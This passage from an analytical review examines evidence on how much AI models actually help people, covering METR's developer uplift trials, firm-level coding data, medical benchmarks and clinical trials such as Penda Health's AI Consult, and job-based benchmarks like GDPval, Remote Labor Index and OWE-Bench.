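Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The change in time is e^β − 1. Adjusting for the forecast matters because the raw averages give a slowdown of 34%. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder. Developers forecast that they would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others.

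### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some support for five. Two concern the developers' knowledge. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew well. They also relied on information that nobody had written down. One explained that a line of code had to stay for compatibility with older versions, but the model had no access to that information.

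The projects were also hard for the models. They averaged about ten years old and over 1.1 million lines of code. Developers reported that AI sometimes edited unrelated parts of the program. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted. In the analysed screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up the output and 4% waiting for it.

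The fifth explanation is overconfidence. The developers didn't have to use AI and could have stopped if they had noticed it was slowing them down, but apparently they didn't notice.

These explanations are more tentative than the main result because, as the researchers warn, 246 tasks are too few to compare subgroups reliably.

### Objections to the slowdown

The trial had only 16 developers, and its 95% confidence interval, from 2% to 39% longer with AI, barely excludes no effect. The interval also treats tasks as independent, although each developer completed many of them. If AI helps some people and hinders others, a trial of another 16 developers could produce a result outside that range. A LessWrong post, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates that repeated trials could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown. That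 wider range assumes that results vary as much as they do across medical and economic trials, so it is more a caution about the small sample than a measurement.

Inexperience with the tools, another objection, doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours did work faster with AI, but this is only one person.

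Perhaps the developers did more than the task required when they could use AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with it, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Those who said their tasks had grown were slowed less than the others, which counts against this explanation.

The time measurements are fairly reliable. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when calculated from recording length and 24% when calculated from the developers' own reports.

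The developers knew their code well, which limits how widely the result applies more than it casts doubt on the result itself. The researchers chose experts on large, mature projects, and say their findings are consistent with big gains for people starting a new program or working on unfamiliar code. The models are also outdated now, as most of the work took place in February and March 2025.

### The follow-up that developers avoided

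METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results and gives reasons to distrust them. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Equivalent change in tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
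| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | −16% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | +22% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | +4% |

Both follow-up results are speed-ups, but both intervals include zero. The post calls the first "a speedup of -18%", which readers could mistake for a slowdown because of the minus sign. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present the figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost, when METR itself considers the data unreliable.

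The change since the first trial, from +19% to −18%, is harder to attribute to chance, because it is about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. But six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second estimate, and those who returned may differ from those who didn't.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

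Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and the other two take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total time for all ten from 56 hours to 19.2, or by 66%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a cut of 5%, even though a fair coin flip decides which of those eight are done with AI.

Other problems bias the estimate in the same direction. Some developers did not finish some of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. If they dropped the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it was. Some developers also did other work while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long the task with AI had taken.

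METR (2026) therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the estimate. That is plausible, but it partly assumes that developers avoided the trial because AI really does help them more, and the first trial showed that developers can misjudge how much AI helps them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people regardless of how much AI helped them.

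The missing tasks also make it harder to define the gain from AI. A developer who builds something in two hours that would have taken 20 may not have saved 18 hours, because without AI the job might not have been worth doing. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, a METR note from May 2026, distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work, which can differ widely. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers that month, and the median answer was that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts that the gain is that large, and its first trial supports that doubt, because developers in it believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

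The remedies METR considered include running shorter trials with higher pay, giving everyone the same task, and assigning each person to work with or without AI for the whole trial. Assigning people this way would stop them from holding back individual tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit anyone who dislikes working without AI.

### One task and two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, gave all participants AI, randomly assigning them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run as fast as possible. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

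This design removes the main reasons for avoiding the trial, since participants never have to work without AI and can't hold back the tasks that suit it. It also tests the claim behind most leaderboards, that switching to a better model makes people more productive.

The pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. Its result, a 1.8-times speed-up over Opus 4.6, would mean a total speed-up of 3.6 times if Opus 4.6 halves the time that people need alone, but only about 1.5 times if Opus 4.6 makes them take 19% longer, as the tools of early 2025 did.

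The 1.8 also depends on how quickly progress levels off, so a large saving in time can go with a small difference in the finished work. As a hypothetical example, if the Opus group had cut the script's running time by 48% after 4.4 hours and by 50% after eight, the Fable group would have needed to be only two percentage points ahead at 4.4 hours to get the same 1.8.

Running time is also an unusually convenient goal, because an agent can make a change, time the script and try again without needing a maintainer's opinion or knowledge of the project's history. Such a task lacks much of what slowed the developers in 2025. A gain here is good evidence that the newer model helps with measurable optimisation problems, but weaker evidence that it helps with maintaining a large program.

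To find out how well benchmark gains predict uplift, researchers would need to test many models on many tasks and compare the gains in score with the time saved. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes a set of 50 tasks that engineers would complete with each new model. This would cost roughly $10,000 per model, far less than developing a frontier model. To save money, the proposal would estimate how long the tasks take without AI instead of measuring it, so its figures for total uplift would be only as accurate as those estimates. Comparisons between models would be more reliable, provided that engineers don't repeat tasks they have already solved.

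### Faster coding without much more software

Even an accurate measure of how much AI helps one developer isn't enough to predict how much more software a company will produce. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied this with records from Jellyfish, a company whose product tracks engineering teams' work. The paper's August version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

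The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes in output at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that hadn't yet. If output rose from 100 to 140 at the first group and from 100 to 110 at the second, they would attribute 30 of the 40 extra units to AI. This is valid only if output at both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. They argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small pilots took, which has little to do with a firm's growth. That is reasonable, but choosing at random which firms adopted first would have given stronger evidence.

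They separate agents from assistants, which suggest code as a person types.

| Measure | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant) |

For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work. To check whether each task had become bigger instead, Chen and Stratton predicted how long an engineer would need for it. They found no sign that tasks had grown.

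They trace the shortfall to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. Suppose a team submits 100 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 110. Agents raise submissions to 123, but each one takes more effort to check, so the reviewers can handle only 105. The team submits 23% more pull requests but finishes only 5% more, and the other 18 wait in a queue.

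Some of the gap may come from agents writing wordier code. In that case, 30% more lines wouldn't mean 30% more useful work, and output could rise less than lines of code even without a bottleneck. The rise in pull requests and the longer reviews suggest that wordiness isn't the only cause. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November revision with data up to August 2026 from 655 firms, and reads it as further support for the view that developers now produce code faster than they can read it.

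*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern with other data. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* App stores received more new apps, but people didn't download more of them in total.

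Demirer and colleagues explain this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is low. In a standard production formula with that elasticity and equal weights,

output = (0.5·A⁻³ + 0.5·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work that AI speeds up and H is the human work that it doesn't. Both start at 1, so output starts at 1. If A rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even with an unlimited A it could rise by only 26%. The equal weights are chosen for illustration, but with any weights the human part eventually sets a ceiling.

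Counts of code can therefore greatly overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents have probably more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher gets done. The argument assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

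### The model, the user and the organisation

A model with a high benchmark score can fail to help developers because it can't do the real task. In 2025, METR found early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix in the projects from its first trial, but usually left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that checks only the core would have passed such work, but a developer would have had to finish it. Newer models do far better, but none of the six that Hong tested on actual work from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

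A capable model can also fail to help because people use it badly, by giving it the wrong tasks or persisting after it has failed. One developer in the 2025 trial spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the work and doing it by hand. Several said they used AI too much because they were in a study. The paper is inconsistent about how much this overuse mattered. Its text reports no clear effect, but a chart caption says that developers who experimented with AI or used it as much as possible were slowed more than those who used it normally. Researchers could test whether poor use reduces the benefit by training a random half of the developers and giving everyone the same model.

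Even if the model works and people use it well, their organisation may be unable to handle what they produce. METR's trials would largely miss this problem because they counted the time of the developer who wrote the code but not the reviewer's. For example, a developer could save an hour while a colleague spends two extra hours reviewing the code.

Reviews may take longer because there is more code, because the code is worse, or both. Chen and Stratton found that more of it needs revision, which suggests that quality plays a part. A better model would improve the quality but could also produce still more code to check. Demirer and colleagues expect AI to relieve such bottlenecks as it improves, but firms would have to trust it with some of the reviewing.

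## Medical test scores and results with patients and the public

As with AI-written code, a good answer from a medical AI helps only if someone can use it. Developers cite high scores on medical exam questions as early evidence that a model is ready for clinics, according to *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026). Many of those scores come from MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. Researchers have tested this evidence by altering the questions and by giving the models to members of the public and to clinicians.

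### Taking away the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether that was now the right choice, which left 68 questions. In the example they print, the original answer was "Reassurance". Here is an invented question of the same kind:

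> A healthy three-day-old girl has a little blood-stained vaginal discharge. She is feeding well and the examination is otherwise normal. What is the best next step?
> A. Blood clotting tests
> B. Pelvic ultrasound
> C. Antibiotics
> D. Reassurance

In the altered version, option D reads "None of the other answers". The bleeding is a harmless effect of losing the mother's hormones after birth, so D is correct in both versions.

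Six models, all now old, answered both versions, reasoning step by step before choosing an answer. The article's table identifies the models by number, but its text gives different score drops for three of those numbers, so the names of three models are uncertain.

| Model, by the table | Model, by the text | Original | Altered | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
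| o3-mini | o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The printed confidence intervals also seem to have been calculated for 74 questions instead of 68, because every limit is a whole number of 74ths. This hardly matters for the large drops in score, but DeepSeek-R1's drop is a net change of only six questions. It would be significant in an exact test only if no answer had changed from wrong to right.

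Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions, because the medicine is the same. They conclude that the models rely partly on familiar answer patterns and that exam scores overstate the models' robustness.

But the change probably also makes the questions harder. To answer the original, a model only has to rank reassurance above the other three options, while in the altered version it has to reject all three as not good enough. That is harder because exam questions that ask for the "best next step" often include a defensible second choice. About a third of the altered questions failed the clinician's check, which also suggests that the change adds difficulty. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how many points they would have lost.

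Bedi and colleagues also say that a system whose accuracy falls from 80% to 42% would be unreliable in clinics, where unusual cases are common. But an unusual answer option differs from an unusual patient, and clinical cases don't come with four options to choose from, so the study is better evidence about the score than about performance in clinics. The two models built for reasoning lost the least accuracy, as reasoning models did when researchers moved the right answers in MMLU. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable, with two of the 15 pairs swapping places and one tie broken.

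Newer tests are designed to avoid familiar questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that researchers can regenerate, so that a model can't simply have memorised it.

### The public with and without a chatbot

The writer of an exam question has already selected the relevant facts. Andrew Bean, who also led the large review of benchmark validity, ran a randomised study with colleagues at Oxford to find out what happens when ordinary people have to supply those facts themselves. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and later in Nature Medicine.

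The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. For each scenario they read, they had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group used whatever source they would normally turn to.

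| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The models could answer nearly all of the cases correctly, at least on the first measure, but the people using them mostly did not end up with those answers.

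The conversations show that communication failed in both directions. Many participants described only some of their symptoms, often in a short first message, and models sometimes misinterpreted what they were told. In one case, two people sent similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The models named a relevant condition in most conversations, but usually alongside incorrect ones, and participants often failed to pick out the right one.

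A better model may help only a little, as an example with hypothetical numbers shows. Suppose people give the model the decisive facts 70% of the time, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and people accept that suggestion 50% of the time. The chance of success is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 33%. A model that always named the right condition would raise it only to 35%. A model that asked better questions, or gave one clear recommendation instead of a list, could raise it much more, but a benchmark of finished case descriptions wouldn't measure either skill.

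The Oxford team also tried replacing the participants with language models instructed to play the patient, a cheap and popular way to test medical chatbots. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results poorly predicted where people would fail. This is probably because a language model has the scenario in its prompt, repeats the details in full, and processes all of a long reply. A person may forget to mention a stiff neck or lose patience halfway through. Such a simulation tests whether two models can exchange information, but the problems arose when people used the models.

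One fair objection to the study is that its participants were acting. Someone with a real headache has a stronger reason to describe it well, although pain and fear could make the description worse. Another objection is that the three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more follow-up questions. Neither explains why the same models did so well alone. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* cites the study as one of several that found a large gap between evaluation and deployment. It attributes the gap to unstated assumptions, such as that questions will be clean and complete, rather than to bad benchmark design.

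### Sadness and false beliefs in the question

Patients' messages also include things that exam questions leave out, such as how they feel and what they think is wrong. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) measured how these additions affect models' answers. Bengio and colleagues cite this experiment with warm-sounding models as a sign that some harms surface only during deployment.

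In one study, researchers took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the result. They then tested the original and warm versions on questions that included 500 from MedQA. The study didn't involve any deployment.

| Questions | Extra errors by the warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| MedQA, as written | 8.6 |
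| Average of four benchmarks, as written | 7.4 |
| The same, with the user expressing sadness | 11.9 |
| The same, with the user stating a false belief | 11.0 |

The widely quoted rise of 10 to 30 points comes from the paper's abstract, but the average effect on plain questions is smaller. To check that the warm style, not the extra training, caused the effect, the researchers trained two of the models on cold, terse replies instead. Those models did about as well as the originals or better.

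Ibrahim and colleagues say that standard tests may miss this problem, because scores on MMLU and GSM8K barely changed for four of the five models. But MedQA is also a standard test, and it showed the problem even without sad remarks added to the questions. The experiment gives good reason to choose a benchmark close to the intended use and to add the kinds of remarks users make. It gives less support to the claim that only deployment can reveal such harms.

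### 307,000 calls with clinicians

The other study that Bengio and colleagues cite here sounds like the largest deployment of all. They write that models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 "real interactions". The study comes from Hippocratic AI, a company that makes a system for talking to patients by phone.

In *A New Realm of AI Safety & Validation*, Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, reports that 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians, all licensed in the US, evaluated 307,038 calls with its system. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes what appears to be the same exercise, with a count of 306,965, and places it before real-world deployment. In the first tier of testing, clinicians talked to the system and flagged safety concerns. Real people took part in these interactions, but this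 was a test with professionals rather than a record of care.

A nurse who plays a patient knows which symptoms count. The Oxford participants didn't, and much of the information was lost as a result. A test with clinicians therefore can't show how well the system works with a confused caller. It can find large numbers of wrong or dangerous statements, and several hundred thousand calls will turn up rare ones that a benchmark of a few hundred items would miss.

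The two accounts also reach nearly opposite conclusions from the exercise. Bengio and colleagues use it to show that unsafe answers persist despite good scores. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* reports that safety improved over four versions of the system and concludes that thorough testing before release can "ensure AI safety". Both can be partly right, since a test that finds faults lets developers fix them. But "ensure" is far too strong, because the exercise ended before patients used the system.

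### AI Consult in Nairobi

The best evidence that models can help in real care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a supervised internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that runs GPT-4o inside the clinics' electronic records.

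The tool reviews the notes whenever a clinician finishes a field such as diagnosis or prescription. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one means advice is available. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician always makes the final decision. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study reports 39,849 visits from January to April 2025, although the two groups in its table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

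| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period | Visits with an error avoided, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% | 8.8 |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 7.2 |

The last column covers the main period. Together with the percentages, it implies that with the tool, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

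The study's main weakness is that the raters saw only the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, because the tool prompted them for missing details. A fuller note can make the same care look better. The raters also agreed with each other only a little more than chance (0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is a smaller problem because random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff took part in the analysis. Staff from both OpenAI and Penda are among the authors.

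Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of good care. Those who had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medicine (12.3%), apparently because some people wanted the medicine.

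### Training, speed and red alerts

The table shows that the tool improved diagnosis and treatment much less in the first month, when clinicians had it but little support. Clinicians mostly ignored its advice at that stage. Those with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as clinicians whose alerts were recorded but never shown to them.

The tool had been slow when many clinicians used it at once, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Penda also had respected colleagues in each clinic explain the tool and coach the others. Managers showed each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient left to collect medicine, so Penda asked them to write during the visit. After these changes, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell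 to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

The model was GPT-4o throughout, so a better model can't explain the improvement. Penda had decided against slower reasoning models because advice that arrives after the decision is useless. But the comparison between the months isn't randomised, and Penda was still adjusting the prompts and alert thresholds in the first month, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from coaching. The extra care also lengthened the median visit, from 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 with it.

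Clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits whose first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and held steady in the other group. Part of the drop could be clinicians learning what to write to avoid a red result.

Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but in some cases the tool failed to prevent harm. Early in the study, when alerts didn't always appear on screen, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had issued red alerts recommending oxygen.

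### A trial that counted treatment failures

An independent team needed to test whether fewer errors on paper meant healthier patients. Academic researchers led the next trial, but it was only partly independent because some of its authors were Penda staff. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

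The outcome measured was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

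The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. If failures were common at that clinic, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. The interval includes 1, so the trial didn't show a benefit even after adjustment.

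The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from the tool. The researchers had planned for failures to fall from 2% to 1%, or 10 fewer per 1,000 patients. Their best estimate was five fewer, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They calculate that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so any tool has little room to improve outcomes.

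The gains appeared again in 2,000 reviewed visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient, and the model cost $0.04. But clinicians treated fevers with antibiotics as often as before.

Clinicians may have used the advice less because the trial added no incentives to follow it, which could explain part of the result. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But clinicians followed it in full in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The trial also started four days after the earlier study's rollout ended, in nearly the same clinics, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from the alerts. That would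 shrink the difference between the groups.

The two Penda studies together show the risk of relying on any single measure. A benchmark score is a proxy for good advice, and good notes are a proxy for healthy patients. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* argues that no benchmark, however well designed, can establish whether such a proxy tracks the real outcome. In this case, even a trial with thousands of patients couldn't establish that.

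### Who describes the case and who checks the answer

GPT-4o was one of the three models in the Oxford study, and AI Consult used it in both Penda studies. The releases differed, but the model's medical knowledge can't easily explain why the public did no better with its help while clinicians made fewer errors.

The Oxford and Penda studies differed most in where the model got its information. In Oxford, the model had only what a member of the public thought to type. At Penda, it had a clinician's notes, with vital signs, examination findings and test results. Those notes are much closer to an exam question, because a professional has already picked out the relevant facts. A MedQA score should therefore predict a model's performance at Penda better than its performance with the public.

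A clinician can also reject a bad suggestion, which most patients can't, although the clinicians in the 2026 trial rejected plenty of good advice too. The ability to reject bad advice still matters. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical harm with a randomised study of physicians, concludes that common models give much valid advice but could cause severe harm if people treat it as a complete consultation.

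A chat service in which patients described their own symptoms and a doctor checked the reply would test the two factors separately. *Conversational Medical AI* (2024) comes close. It reports a randomised experiment with 926 cases that added a physician-supervised AI agent called Mo to an existing medical advice chat. General practitioners rated 95% of Mo's 298 complete conversations good or excellent. This suggests that patients can supply the information if a doctor oversees the exchange, though the ratings don't show whether anyone's health improved or how often a doctor had to step in.

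How well a tool fits into clinicians' work matters even when the people who give it information and check its output don't change. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes the first version of AI Consult, which required clinicians to press a button and choose one of several prompts. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The later version ran automatically and interrupted only for serious problems.

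The studies compared here also differ in country, task and measure of success, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributes. A cleaner experiment would give patients the same model in every arm and vary only who takes the history and whether a clinician reviews the answer.

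## Benchmarks built from paid work

Trials with developers, patients and clinicians measure how a model performs in real use, but they are slow and usually cover only a few models. A faster option is to use benchmarks whose tasks resemble real jobs.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, along with the client's brief and files for each.

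| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person needs | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average, median 11.5 |
| Who judges | Professionals in the same occupation, who don't know which work is the model's | Evaluators who stand in for the client |
| What counts as success | The model's work is better than the human's or as good | A reasonable client would accept the whole project |
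| Best first result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus, an agent) |

Both sets of results appeared in autumn 2025. GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval and 1.7%, or four projects, on the Remote Labor Index. Depending on which score they saw, readers would have expected AI either to do a good deal of office work soon or to be nearly useless to a freelancer's clients.

### A presentation and a house

In one GDPval task, a manufacturing engineer has to design a cable reel stand for use in testing a mining vehicle. The engineer has to present the design in a PDF with pictures of the 3D model, but doesn't have to submit the model itself. One Remote Labor Index project requires architectural plans and a 3D model of a shipping-container home, based on an existing design.

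A submission with clear slides and plausible pictures could win the first comparison even if the 3D model behind them had faults. The second job requires files that open, plans that match the model and a house design that stays consistent from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often failed to maintain this consistency, and also delivered damaged files or left parts out.

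Requiring the whole project to be acceptable lowers scores sharply. A model that does each part of a ten-part project acceptably 70% of the time would score 70% on a benchmark that tested the parts separately. If failures were independent, it would deliver an acceptable project only 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% of the time. Real faults tend to occur together, so the drop would be smaller, but a longer project still gives a model many more chances to fail.

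The two benchmarks also cover different work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index has many projects in animation, product design and architecture, where models of the time were weak. The gap between 47.6% and 2.5% therefore reflects both a stricter standard and different skills, and the published scores don't show how much each contributes.

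GDPval's percentage counts a tie as a success for both sides, so two equally good workers would each score above 50% if there were any ties. If judges call a share t of the comparisons ties, equal workers each score (1 + t) / 2, which is 55% when one comparison in ten is a tie. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% was therefore further from equality than its distance from 50% suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the best models as "approaching industry experts", which is fair for the quality of a single piece of work.

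All of these models are now several generations old. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons with professionals. Two equally good workers would each reach that score only if judges called 42% of comparisons ties, so models were probably ahead of the professionals on GDPval's tasks a year ago. Whole jobs have proved harder. The recent models that Hong tried on Epoch AI's work still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

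### Engineering scored on hidden cases

Human judges are expensive, and they can miss faults that appear only when someone uses the work. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) used computers to score the work in *OWE-Bench*. Their company, Mercor, recruited engineers and scientists to write 26 tasks, such as speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft and forecasting a storm surge. The tasks imitate professional work but don't come from paid jobs.

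An agent gets a working but poor starting solution, some cases to test against and 4 to 18 hours. It never sees the hidden cases that determine its score. There is no pass mark, and each task's result r becomes a percentage:

score = (r − b) / (c − b)

In this formula, b is the result of the starting solution and c is an estimate of the best attainable result. On the aircraft task, b is 0.227 and c is 1, so a design with a result of 0.60 scores 48%. Results below b score 0%. Because c is sometimes an exact answer and sometimes an informed guess, and no engineers took the test for comparison, a score of 48% doesn't mean 48% of what a human engineer could do.

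Claude Fable 5.2 came first of 14 models with 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%. The scores are low partly because Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a frontier agent already averaged two-thirds of the way from b to c. They kept only 26 of roughly 400 tasks that had passed automated checks. The scores therefore measure performance on problems that are hard for agents, and an engineering firm's ordinary work probably includes many easier ones.

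For 21 of the tasks, the team could also score each solution on the cases the agent had been given. The three strongest models averaged 64 on those cases and 48 on the hidden ones. Across all 14 models, the gap was 18 points. When the team showed each model the log of its own run and asked it to predict both scores, the predicted gap was only 5.5 points.

Three tasks account for just over half of the 18-point gap, and the gap on the median task was 10 points. In two of those three tasks, the hidden cases deliberately came from different machines or regions, so a drop was to be expected. In nine tasks, the hidden cases were drawn the same way as the visible ones, and in five of those the gap was at most about 3 points.

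The models ranked in nearly the same order on the hidden cases as on the visible ones. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which fell from fifth to eighth. Model rankings were similarly stable when Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet.

### A bracket that leans

Argon's work on one of the design tasks shows how a solution can fit its examples but fail on new cases. The task is to write software that reads technical drawings of machined parts and rebuilds each part as an editable 3D model. The drawings show several views of a part but give no dimensions. The agent has 16 hours and a set of example drawings with the correct 3D models.

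In Argon's best attempt out of eight, the software perfectly rebuilt the two example parts shown in the paper, scoring 1.00 on each. Cole and colleagues then ran it on hidden parts of the same kinds. One was a flange, a flat piece used to join other parts. The software made its outline too large and cut back the top edge, scoring 0.14. The other was a bracket with a leaning upright, which the software rebuilt as a short, straight block, scoring 0.00.

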